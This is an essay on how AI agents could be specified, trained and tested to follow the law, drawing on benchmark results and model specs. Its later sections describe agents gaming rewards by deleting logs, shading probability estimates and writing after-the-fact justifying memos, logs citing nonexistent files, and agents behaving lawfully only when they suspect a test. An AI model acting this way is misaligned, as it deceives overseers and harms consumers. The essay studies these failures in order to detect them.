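Judges limit their own discretion with canons of construction, which are traditional rules of thumb for reading legal texts. Under one canon, for example, they should not supply what the text leaves out. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) tested whether similar instructions would make models agree more. The study used 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models, rather than statutes. Five open models judged whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

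The models often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model differed from the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one differed more than 85 percent of the time. Without instructions about interpretation, all five models tended to read the rules broadly. An agent that does this would be cautious about prohibitions but might read exemptions too generously.

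He and colleagues then applied the five rules that caused the most disagreement to 5,000 conversations. They tried 12 interpretive strategies in turn, telling all five models to follow the same one each time. Two were general instructions to read the rule narrowly or broadly, and ten came from specific canons.

They measured disagreement with entropy. If a share p of the judges says that a reply complies, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the judges split evenly. For all five rules, entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy to follow. Shared strategies therefore helped, though which ones helped depended on the rule. Many reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

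In a second experiment, one model judged each conversation against a rule under all 12 strategies, and another rewrote the rule to bring the verdicts closer together. A rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" started with an average entropy of 0.413, about what you would get if one of the 12 verdicts differed from the rest in every conversation. After the rewrite, the average was 0.033, as if one verdict differed in about one conversation out of twelve.

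Agreement improved greatly, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule may still not mean what its author intended. One original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version only forbade them to "promote or condone" it. A reply that never mentions torture arguably breaks the first rule but clearly satisfies the second. A lawyer would probably see a substantial change in meaning, but most of the seven people who reviewed the rewrites did not.

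An AI agent can't rewrite a statute, but a developer could rewrite its own instructions to the agent, such as a rule about when to stop and ask a human. Canons of interpretation are easier to apply to real law, but a biased agent could also misuse them. Some canons favor broad readings and others favor narrow ones, so an agent that picks a canon after seeing which answer helps its principal can make almost any result look principled. The developer should therefore decide in advance which canons the agent will use.

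### How having a client changes the reading

Lera and colleagues note that litigants and their lawyers are often self-serving and overconfident about their cases, and cite several studies. In one from 1993, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the same file from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and assigned each to one side. Participants on the injured motorcyclist's side predicted a considerably larger award than those on the other side, even though everyone could earn a bonus for an accurate prediction. A later experiment found that the gap was much smaller when people read the file before learning which side they were on.

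Professional experience doesn't eliminate this. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to set a minimum goal for a case heading to trial, and reported in 2010 that 44 percent had failed to reach theirs. In a 1999 experiment by Bryan Cloyd and Brian Spilker, tax professionals looked disproportionately for court cases that supported the answer their client wanted, then overestimated the strength of the client's position.

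The obvious way to test AI models would be to copy the motorcycle study. A researcher could give a model the file from a lease dispute, tell it in half the trials that it works for the tenant and in the other half that it works for the landlord, and always ask for the tenant's chance of winning. An impartial model would give the same number either way. If its estimate is 60 percent when it works for the tenant and 40 percent when it works for the landlord, it is biased by about ten points toward whichever side it works for.

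The evidence on models is less direct. The closest study, Bhalla and Gligorić's *SWAY* (2026), isn't about law. They kept the content of a question the same, varied whether the person asking seemed to favor or oppose a claim, and measured how far this shifted six models' agreement with the claim. The models shifted more when the asker sounded more certain. A principal who writes "I'm sure this is legal, but please check" may therefore get a less honest check than one who just asks.

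Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their legal interviews, where models turned a client's untested story into analysis that favored the client. In their main example, a client believes that something is legally invalid. The model asks questions that invite the client to confirm this theory, then states it as a conclusion in the memo. Either bias toward the client or too little curiosity would produce this behavior. Zhang and colleagues didn't assign the models to opposite sides of the same dispute, so we can't tell from their results which was the problem. The models did worst with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk.

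Better models may not solve this. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested how models respond to false legal material that looks authoritative. On one measure of resistance to such material, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS scored 13.4 percent, while the much smaller Qwen-3 8B scored 20.3 percent. These models come from different developers, so size may not fully explain the gap. But the larger models in the study also gained more from valid sources, which suggests that they relied on whatever material they were given. Such a model can make good use of a real court decision supplied by its principal, but a slanted memo could also mislead it.

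An agent might also treat people differently because of who they are. Lawfare's proceedings describe a hypothetical law-following agent that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, and therefore refuses a man's request but grants the same request from a woman. Such an agent could itself violate antidiscrimination law.

### What ten points of bias would change

The furniture shop's 10,000 messages show how much a lean toward the principal could matter. Sending them is worth $40,000 to the shop, and losing a lawsuit over them would cost $5 million. Suppose the agent always underestimates the merits probability by ten points, so that it estimates 45 percent when the chance that the messages are unlawful is 55 percent.

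| Standard | An accurate agent sends if the true merits probability is | A biased agent sends if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Liability minimization, pure form | Never sends | Never sends |
| Liability minimization, net form, 1% enforcement | Below 80% | Below 90% |
| Liability minimization, net form, 50% enforcement | Below 1.6% | Below 11.6% |
| Best-reading compliance | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Good-faith standard, 40% support | 60% or lower | 70% or lower |

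The bias moves every cutoff by ten points except under the pure form, but the consequences differ. The net-form agent makes its most expensive mistake when the law is probably on its side and plaintiffs are eager to sue. If the true merits probability is 10 percent and the enforcement probability is 50 percent, the biased agent estimates the legal risk at zero. It sends the messages, and the shop has an expected loss of $210,000. After a few losses like that, the shop would want a more accurate agent.

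Under best-reading compliance, the bias can be profitable for the shop. Suppose the true merits probability is 55 percent and the enforcement probability is 1 percent. An accurate agent would refuse to send the messages, but the biased agent sends them. The expected liability is $27,500, so the shop gains $12,500 on average. The harm falls on consumers, most of whom will never sue. The good-faith standard has the same problem. At a true merits probability of 65 percent, the biased agent sends messages that an accurate one would withhold, and the shop gains $7,500 on average.

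So a company has good reason to fix a bias in an agent meant to minimize the company's liability, at least where people sue often, but much less reason to fix one in an agent meant to follow the best reading of the law. This is awkward for anyone who prefers best-reading compliance, and it means somebody other than the company probably has to check for the bias.

The safety margin for near-ties would help here too. If a best-reading agent asks a human whenever its estimate is between 40 and 60 percent, it sends messages on its own only when the estimate is below 40. With ten points of bias, the true merits probability is still below 50 percent, so the agent does nothing on its own that an accurate agent would refuse. But the margin has to be at least as large as the bias, so a developer must measure the bias to choose the margin sensibly.

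### Getting the agent to consider the other side

Asking the same question many times won't remove a bias, because every answer leans the same way. Telling the model to be impartial may not be enough either. Bhalla and Gligorić found that an instruction not to be sycophantic reduced the shift only moderately, and sometimes backfired. Having the model consider what it would answer if the asker had suggested the opposite worked much better. It brought the shift close to zero for all six models, and they still responded to genuine evidence. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* also found that some models resisted false authorities unexpectedly well when their task was to pick out the incorrect answer.

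People respond to similar treatment. In a 1997 experiment with the motorcycle case, Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff asked participants to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. This brought the two sides' predictions much closer together, and far more pairs settled. An agent could likewise write the best argument for whoever might sue its principal before estimating the merits probability.

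A developer could go further and hide the principal's side from the model that reads the law, much as some participants read the motorcycle file before learning their role. A separate copy of the model would get a neutral description of the facts that doesn't reveal who is asking or what answer they want. This should work fairly well in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant. It would be harder for the furniture shop, because "May a business send these messages?" strongly suggests that a business wants to send them. The agent could also ask the question as a consumer who had received one of the messages, and compare the two answers. But the principal or its agent still has to write the description, and if it leaves out something important, the separate copy's reading will be wrong too.

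## How each standard can be specified and checked

A developer who has picked one of the three standards still has to put it into words, train a model on it and check whether the model follows it. Some wording already exists in the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish about how their models should behave, and in a European code of practice that lists behaviors developers should look for. None of these documents was written to decide between minimizing expected liability and following the best reading of the law, but each comes closer to one of the two.

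### What the current documents ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec has the plainest rule about the law. Under the February 2025 version, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the assistant "must not engage in illegal activity", including directly taking illegal actions. This is a platform rule, the Spec's highest level of authority, so neither businesses that build on the model nor users can switch it off. The rule includes nothing about penalties or the chance of getting caught, so it is closest to best-reading compliance.

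An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec also told the assistant not to "promote" or "facilitate" illegal activity. Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that this isn't the law, at least in the United States. The narrower rule, without those terms, is better for gray areas because an agent must be able to discuss a doubtful plan with its principal without breaking a rule.

The rule settles the $10 wage offer but not the onion contract. It doesn't specify what an agent should do about an action that is 45 percent likely to be illegal. OpenAI could fill that gap by adding examples, without changing the rule. An article in Lawfare compares the Model Spec to case law because the Spec pairs each principle with sample prompts and examples of good and bad answers. A model would probably learn more about the intended threshold from twenty worked examples of close legal questions than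 from a word like "reasonable".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists keeping the company's "license to operate" among three goals. It explains that these are goals for the company and not instructions for the model, which should follow the rules and the people entitled to instruct it. OpenAI can therefore consider its own legal exposure when it writes the rules, without the model ever weighing that exposure. I think this division of labor is sensible because people at a company can be held accountable for such a choice. However, users can't tell which rules reflect the law and which reflect the company's caution.

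Anthropic took a different approach in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, contrasts the Model Spec's rules, each with a specific authority, with the constitution's account of what makes Claude what it is. The constitution suggests that Claude ask what an exemplary professional would do in its position, then adjust for how Claude differs from a human. Good professionals obey the law and warn clients about bad plans, so this test is closest to the good-faith standard.

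Asking what an exemplary professional would do leaves a lot open, because exemplary tax advisers and trial lawyers work to very different thresholds. The constitution also asks Claude to weigh legal harm to Anthropic, which adds an element of minimizing the developer's liability. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that the constitution's section on Anthropic's more specific guidelines is brief and abstract. Shany finds it unclear what sources those guidelines draw on and how they rank against each other. Knowing both would help a model answer a close legal question.

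Developers who sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and who make the most capable models, agree to assess certain risks, including a propensity for "lawlessness". This roughly means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that would bind a person in the same situation, or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. The definition uses the shortcut of treating the agent as if it were human. "Reasonable regard" sounds like a good-faith standard, and the clause on affected people covers victims who would never sue, whom a liability minimizer would ignore. But the code doesn't set a threshold, so it's unclear whether an agent that regularly acts on positions with 40 percent support would count as lawless.

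Models seem to follow these documents more closely than they used to. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used an automated auditor to test models in difficult scenarios, then checked suspicious transcripts against each company's document. Violations of Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and violations of the Model Spec fell from 11.7 percent for GPT-4o to 3.6 percent for GPT-5.2. The study was done from outside the companies, so it can't establish what caused the improvement. But as models get better at following these documents, it matters more that the documents contain no definite instructions for gray areas.

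### O'Keefe's pseudocode

Cullen O'Keefe, the first author of the main proposal for law-following AI, sketched something more definite in a 2022 post, *Law-Following AI 1*. Suppose an agent is considering an action, X, that would benefit its principal. It should follow this procedure:

1. If X is clearly illegal, don't do it.
2. If X may be illegal, give a legal adviser, the "Counselor", all the relevant information in an unbiased way. Get the Counselor's opinion on the expected legal consequences, weigh them against the benefit to the principal, and decide.
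3. Otherwise, do X.

The Counselor could be a human lawyer, a separate AI system or a routine inside the agent. It estimates the outcome of an idealized dispute in which everyone knows the relevant facts and neither side has better lawyers. O'Keefe wanted the idealization because a smart enough agent could reduce its actual liability by hiding what it knew or corrupting a trial. He also rejected the simpler goal of minimizing violations, which would make an agent so cautious that nobody could use it.

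The procedure mixes standards by banning clearly illegal actions and applying the net form of liability minimization, with the enforcement probability set to one, to doubtful ones. The furniture shop could earn $40,000 from 10,000 messages and would owe $5 million if they were unlawful. In Case 1, the merits probability is 60 percent, so the idealized liability is $3 million and the agent refuses. In Case 3, it refuses because the messages are clearly illegal. It also refuses in Case 2, even though the messages are 90 percent likely to be lawful, because a 10 percent chance of owing $5 million is still an idealized liability of $500,000. The agent would send the messages only if the merits probability were below 0.8 percent.

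Legislators often set damages high because they expect few victims to sue. An agent that applies those damages as if every victim sued corrects for weak enforcement a second time.

Small sanctions produce the opposite result. If stopping a van in a loading zone is worth $50, and there is a 60 percent chance that it is illegal and carries a $60 fine, the idealized liability is $36 and the agent stops there. That may be acceptable for parking, but it would be alarming for a government agent whose wrongs carry no damages because of immunity. O'Keefe's idealized dispute leaves out procedural matters and anything else that doesn't bear on whether the action was legal, so it might leave out immunity too. The agent would still need a way to decide how much to count in damages for a prisoner's eyesight.

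An agent can also get around the procedure by being selective about what it notices. If "clearly illegal" begins at 95 percent, an agent that wants to go ahead has an incentive to find enough doubt to move the action into the second step. It has an even stronger incentive not to notice a legal question, because then it goes straight to the third step and acts. O'Keefe's list of unsolved problems includes getting the agent to recognize legal uncertainty and ensuring that its training doesn't reward it for staying ignorant of the law.

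Somebody also has to decide which laws count. O'Keefe's definition refers to some defined set of rules, and when a reader objected that foolish, unenforced statutes keep piling up, he replied that he wasn't proposing that AI follow all of them. That answers the objection but leaves an important choice to whoever draws up the list. By 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues were treating that choice as a question for further research.

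### What to reward, and how an agent could cheat

Developers train models partly by rewarding some outputs over others. Each standard needs a different reward, and each reward encourages a different kind of cheating.

**Liability minimization** is the easiest standard to reward. A developer can put the agent in a simulated business and deduct points for every claim it loses. Suppose a violation earns the agent 10 points, the sanction is 100 points, and the simulated victims notice 20 percent of violations. A violation then loses the agent 10 points on average, so the agent learns not to commit it. But if the agent discovers that deleting a log cuts the chance of being noticed to 5 percent, the violation gains it 5 points on average. Training will then teach the agent to commit the violation and delete the log, even though nobody asked it to hide anything. It might also learn to target customers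 who rarely complain.

The developer could penalize the agent for every violation, whether or not the victims notice, since whoever built the simulation knows all the facts. This would remove the reward for hiding evidence. The agent would also learn a standard much closer to O'Keefe's idealized dispute, instead of learning to minimize expected liability.

**Best-reading compliance** needs a verdict on what the law allows, which could come from lawyers, past court decisions or another model. The agent can cheat by persuading the grader, for example by leaving out an awkward fact, sounding more confident than it should, or learning that a particular grader likes dictionary definitions. O'Keefe had the same worry about courts, where a litigant with a better AI might win over a judge who should have ruled the other way. He addressed it by assuming that the judge knows all the facts and that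 both sides have the same AI. A developer can copy this in training by giving the grader the facts directly, along with a brief for the other side.

Another option is to ignore the agent's arguments and reward accurate probabilities. The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, is (p − y)², where p is the estimated probability that the action is unlawful and y is 1 if it turns out to be unlawful and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and over many cases an agent does best by reporting what it thinks. But shading an estimate slightly barely worsens the score. If the true probability is 55 percent, an honest report has an expected score of 0.2475, and a report of 49 percent has an expected score of 0.2511, only 0.0036 worse. If the agent also earns a full point for finishing the task, and can finish it only when its estimate is below 50 percent, it will learn to report 49. So the developer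 should train the estimates separately, in exercises where nothing else depends on the answer.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises a more basic objection to training on the law. An agent that aims at the letter of the law will look for the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't block. One that aims at the spirit has to work out a rule's moral and social purpose, which, Hernandez Delgado argues, returns the developer to the problem of giving AI the right values. The first point is right, and it applies to any reward based on wording alone. But the second seems overstated to me, because two tax lawyers who disagree about whether the rich should pay more can often agree on what a particular anti-avoidance rule is for.

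**A good-faith standard** would reward how the agent reaches its decision. A reviewer might check that the agent gathered the facts, looked for authorities on both sides, estimated the strength of its position and told whoever needed to know. But an agent can pass all of these checks by deciding first and then writing a memo to justify the decision. The Supreme Court dealt with similar human behavior in Schutte, where the pharmacies' lawyers came up with a respectable reading of the law after the fact. Rewarding good memos will therefore produce them, but may not change the agent's decisions.

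A single memo won't reveal that a 40 percent support threshold is failing to screen out weak proposals, but a large number of memos might. Suppose an agent writes memos on 1,000 doubtful proposals, chosen so that lawyers would find adequate support for about half. If every memo finds at least 40 percent support, the threshold isn't screening out any of the proposals, however careful each memo looks.

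### Three tests of lawful behavior

Researchers have started to measure whether agents obey the law in realistic work. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) gave 11 models a folder of 200 photographs and asked them to pick one for a hiking website, a line of T-shirts and caps, or an investor presentation. Half the photographs were public-domain images from the National Park Service, and half were copyrighted images from a commercial stock library. The researchers matched the halves for subject and quality, so an agent could tell them apart only by reading the copyright notice in a file's metadata.

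Each task came in four versions. One was neutral, one included a request to respect copyright law, one conveyed urgency, and one conveyed urgency and included an instruction not to worry about whether the user had the right to use the image. The researchers ran each version 240 times per model and gave the same tasks to 176 people without legal training.

| Share of choices that were copyrighted (website task) | Neutral | Respect copyright | Hurried | Hurried, "don't worry" about rights |
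|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45.0% | 18.3% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 53.3% | 64.6% |

Averaged over all tasks and versions, the models chose a copyrighted image between 27.6 and 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent for people. Half the images were copyrighted, so an agent that ignored copyright and picked at random would have a violation rate of about 50 percent. On the neutral version, every model's rate was between 38 and 50 percent, which isn't much better than chance. The figures for people are rough because each combination of task and version had only about 15 participants.

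The prompts in the last two columns differ by one sentence. Telling Claude 4.5 Opus not to worry about rights cut its violations in half. The other proprietary models in the study also became more careful, while the open-weight models mostly did what the user seemed to want. Hui and colleagues suggest that mentioning copyright may have reminded the proprietary models to check. But an agent that minimized liability would also have a reason to become more careful, because American law allows higher damages for willful infringement and a user who writes "don't worry about it" has created evidence of willfulness. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

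The researchers also read the records of 100 violations. In about 45 percent, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25 percent, it opened the metadata but went ahead anyway, sometimes because it lost track of which image was which and sometimes because it assumed the user had already bought the rights to anything in the project folder. The agent recognized the risk and put the user's instructions first in only about 10 percent. So most of the failures had little to do with which legal standard the agent followed, since an agent that doesn't look at the copyright notice will do badly under all of them.

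People do buy stock photographs and put them in project folders, so an agent that assumes the rights are in order might often be correct. A careful professional would ask the user, but counting the assumption as a violation every time overstates how clearly wrong it is.

Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *EU-Agent-Bench*, tested seven models on European law. They wrote 60 harmless-sounding requests in six areas, including data protection, competition and consumer protection, and expanded them to 600 by rewording. Each request could be carried out legally or illegally. A program then compared the agent's first actions with a rubric that cited the relevant legislation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally 55.3 percent of the time, and the worst, Qwen3 14B, 38.1 percent. (The paper's text puts the gap at 27.4 points, but its own results give 17.2.)

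When Lichkovski and colleagues added the text of the relevant law to Gemini's instructions and told the model to comply, its score barely changed. A one-line reminder had worked much better in Copyright-Bench. A plausible reason is that the copyright reminder was an instruction to look up a simple fact, while the European tasks required agents to apply a general rule to an unfamiliar situation. If so, a developer can't make an agent follow the best reading just by giving it the statute.

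*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MAC-Bench, a larger test that focuses on agents under pressure. It contains 847 rules drawn from European and Chinese data protection law, the EU AI Act and computer security standards. AI systems turned the rules into 4,128 scenarios with working databases, files and user accounts. An auditor checked everything the agent did, as well as the result. This matters because many violations are omissions that don't change how the finished report looks, such as exporting salary data without encrypting it.

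With no pressure, the six models in one comparison all had compliance rates above 94 percent. Zhao and colleagues then rewrote the requests to come from a senior executive with an urgent deadline. All 12 models in the main test still finished at least 81 percent of their tasks, but compliance fell to between 18 and 52 percent. GPT-5 completed 98.2 percent of its tasks with a compliance rate of 35.2 percent. (The rate is an average across rules weighted by severity, not the share of runs that broke no rules.) An appeal to authority lowered compliance by 49 points on average, more than any other single kind of pressure.

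Compliance also depended on how the developer arranged the agents. GPT-4o's compliance rate was 72.1 percent when it worked alone and 38.5 percent in a hierarchy of agents that delegated to each other. It finished more tasks in the hierarchy, so a company that looked only at completed work would choose the less compliant arrangement.

The models in these tests are now old, and the newest would probably score better, but the tests would still cover only rules with a right answer. Hui and colleagues deliberately left out cases where someone could plausibly claim fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and recommended that later tests include them. Without such cases, a perfect score is little evidence of which standard an agent follows. An agent would always choose the public-domain photograph if it followed the best reading, if it followed the pure form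 of liability minimization, or if it followed the net form and thought stock libraries were quick to sue.

Gray areas wouldn't be hard to add. For example, the folder could include an American photograph published in 1955, which is in the public domain if nobody renewed the copyright, along with an incomplete search of the renewal records. Scoring them would be harder, because the right choice would depend on which standard the agent is meant to follow.

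### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test gives an agent two versions of a case that differ in one respect. I propose the pairs below, and I don't know of anyone who has run the whole set. They use the furniture shop again, with $40,000 to gain and $5 million at stake. The good-faith standard requires 40 percent support.

| What changes | Liability minimization, pure form | Liability minimization, net form | Best-reading compliance | Good-faith standard |
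|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement probability rises from 1% to 10% (merits probability 30%) | Refuses both times | Sends, then refuses | Sends both times | Sends both times |
| Merits probability rises from 30% to 55% to 70% (enforcement probability 1%) | Always refuses | Always sends | Sends only at 30% | Sends at 30% and 55% |
| The principal is a shop that can pay $5 million, then one with only $200,000 (merits probability 30%, enforcement probability 10%) | Refuses both times | Refuses, then sends | Sends both times | Sends both times |
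| Notifying consumers becomes compulsory, which raises the enforcement probability from 1% to 20% (merits probability 55%) | Refuses both times | Sends, then refuses | Refuses both times | Sends, then sends with the notice |

Each standard produces a different pattern in its column. The first and third rows distinguish the net form from the other standards, and the second distinguishes best-reading compliance from the good-faith standard. The last row shows whether an agent will give notice even when that is bad for its principal. This row assumes that the agent can't skip the notice, which a net-form agent would consider if the penalty for skipping it were small.

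The third row changes how much the principal can lose. Under every standard, the merits probability should be the same whichever side the principal is on, so a developer should also run the landlord-and-tenant test for bias.

A sentence about weak enforcement might also remind an agent that there is a law to enforce, just as a sentence dismissing copyright in Copyright-Bench seems to have made some models think about copyright. Both versions of a pair should therefore mention enforcement equally prominently and differ only in the stated odds of enforcement.

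The developer can run each pair in two formats. In one, the prompt states the merits probability, which tests only how the agent decides. In the other, the agent has to work out the probability from statutes and cases. If the agent behaves as intended only in the first format, its decision rule works but it is misreading the law.

These tests don't need many runs per pair, because the predictions are as far apart as "always" and "never". They do need many different cases, because asking about the furniture shop in 500 ways mostly gives information about that one case. In EU-Agent-Bench, Lichkovski and colleagues estimated Qwen3 8B's score at between 49.5 and 55.9 percent when they treated every reworded request as independent evidence. The range widened to between 44.5 and 60.8 percent when they accounted for groups of requests being variations on the same 60 originals.

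### Expert panels and records made in advance

Each test case needs a reference value for the merits probability. Court decisions can supply one for old disputes, but a model may have read about those disputes in training. For new cases, the obvious source is a panel of lawyers who read the facts separately and haven't seen the agent's argument.

The organizers should ask each lawyer on a panel for a probability as well as a vote. If 20 lawyers each think that an action is 60 percent likely to be unlawful, all 20 will vote "unlawful", and a close question will look settled. Even with probabilities, the panel's precision is limited. If 12 of 20 lawyers vote "unlawful", the share among all similar lawyers could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent, and narrowing that to within five points would take around 370 lawyers. Test cases should therefore stay well away from the thresholds,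 because a panel can sort cases into probably lawful, close and probably unlawful, but can't tell whether an agent that acts at 49 percent and stops at 51 is stopping at the right point.

For the good-faith standard, the panel would instead judge whether the position has enough support for a careful lawyer to act on it. But the panel can't tell whether the agent believed its own position. A record from before the agent acted can help show whether it did.

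The record should state the facts the agent relied on, the readings it considered, its estimates and its reasons. A liability minimizer's estimates are easier to check than a best-reading agent's. If a liability minimizer gave each of 2,000 unrelated actions a 1 percent chance of drawing a claim, its principal should expect about 20 claims. If 60 arrive, the estimates were too low, and the developer can correct them. A best-reading agent would get much less feedback from the same actions, because most of the 20 expected claims would probably settle without a ruling, and no court would review the other 1,980 actions.

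A timestamp proves that the memo came before the action, but not that it came before the decision. An auditor can test the second point by changing one of the authorities and running the case again. Suppose the heating company's agent keeps its call transcripts and puts the chance that this is lawful at 60 percent. Of those 60 points, 25 depend on an appeals court ruling that a caller who hears a notice and stays on the line has consented. The auditor replaces that ruling with the opposite one, which lowers the chance to 35 percent. That is too low for best-reading compliance and for a good-faith standard that requires 40 percent, so the agent should now delete the transcripts. If it keeps them and produces a new argument, the first memo wasn't the reason for its decision.

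The agent shouldn't be the only one keeping the record. When Hui and colleagues read the logs of agents that had chosen copyrighted images, they found some that referred to files that didn't exist. In a memo, such an agent might sincerely report a check that never happened. MAC-Bench automatically logs every database query and file operation, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account, and a deployer could do the same. The log would show whether the agent opened the statute it cites, but not whether the agent understood it.

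### Agents that suspect a test

These checks all assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. Hernandez Delgado uses the term "performative compliance" for an agent that acts lawfully during an evaluation and differently when oversight weakens. The concern draws on experiments in which capable models recognized that they were being evaluated and changed their behavior to pass.

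The model's written reasoning may not show the difference. Hernandez Delgado warns that a model can leave out or reword the steps that decided whether its action was lawful. A good score is therefore hard to interpret, even when the reasoning looks honest.

The problem is worst for detecting liability minimization, because an agent following that standard should behave well when it thinks it is being observed. Even slight suspicion can raise its estimate of the enforcement probability enough to change its behavior. In Case 3, a net-form agent sends the furniture shop's messages because the enforcement probability is only 0.1 percent. Suppose the agent suspects that there is a 1 percent chance it is being watched, and treats being caught by a tester as no better than being sued. The enforcement probability becomes about 1.1 percent, and the expected liability rises from $4,900 to about $54,000.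 The agent then refuses to send the messages, so the test can't distinguish it from an agent that follows the best reading.

Researchers who study people have the same difficulty and often hide the purpose of the study. Hui and colleagues told their human participants that they were comparing how people and AI make design decisions, and revealed the interest in copyright only afterward. A model trained on thousands of papers about such tests is harder to fool. Replaying real tasks from actual deployments, with private details removed, would be more convincing than inventing a furniture shop. A developer could also compare runs in which a model mentions a possible test with runs in which it doesn't. If the model obeys the law much more often when it mentions a test, its overall score overstates its compliance. Similar results in both groups would be mildly reassuring, although a model can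 suspect a test without mentioning it.

Hernandez Delgado would add monitoring after deployment, and limits on what an agent can do if it behaves worse there than it did in testing. For gray areas, this could mean sending a random sample of an agent's real decisions to a panel of lawyers every month. Knowing that the panel might review any decision would give a liability minimizer another reason to behave well. That would be an advantage here, because it would improve the agent's real work and not just its test results. But the sample has to be large enough to affect the agent's choices. If the lawyers review one decision in 10,000, and a bad one leads only to a correction, a net-form agent will have little reason to change its behavior.
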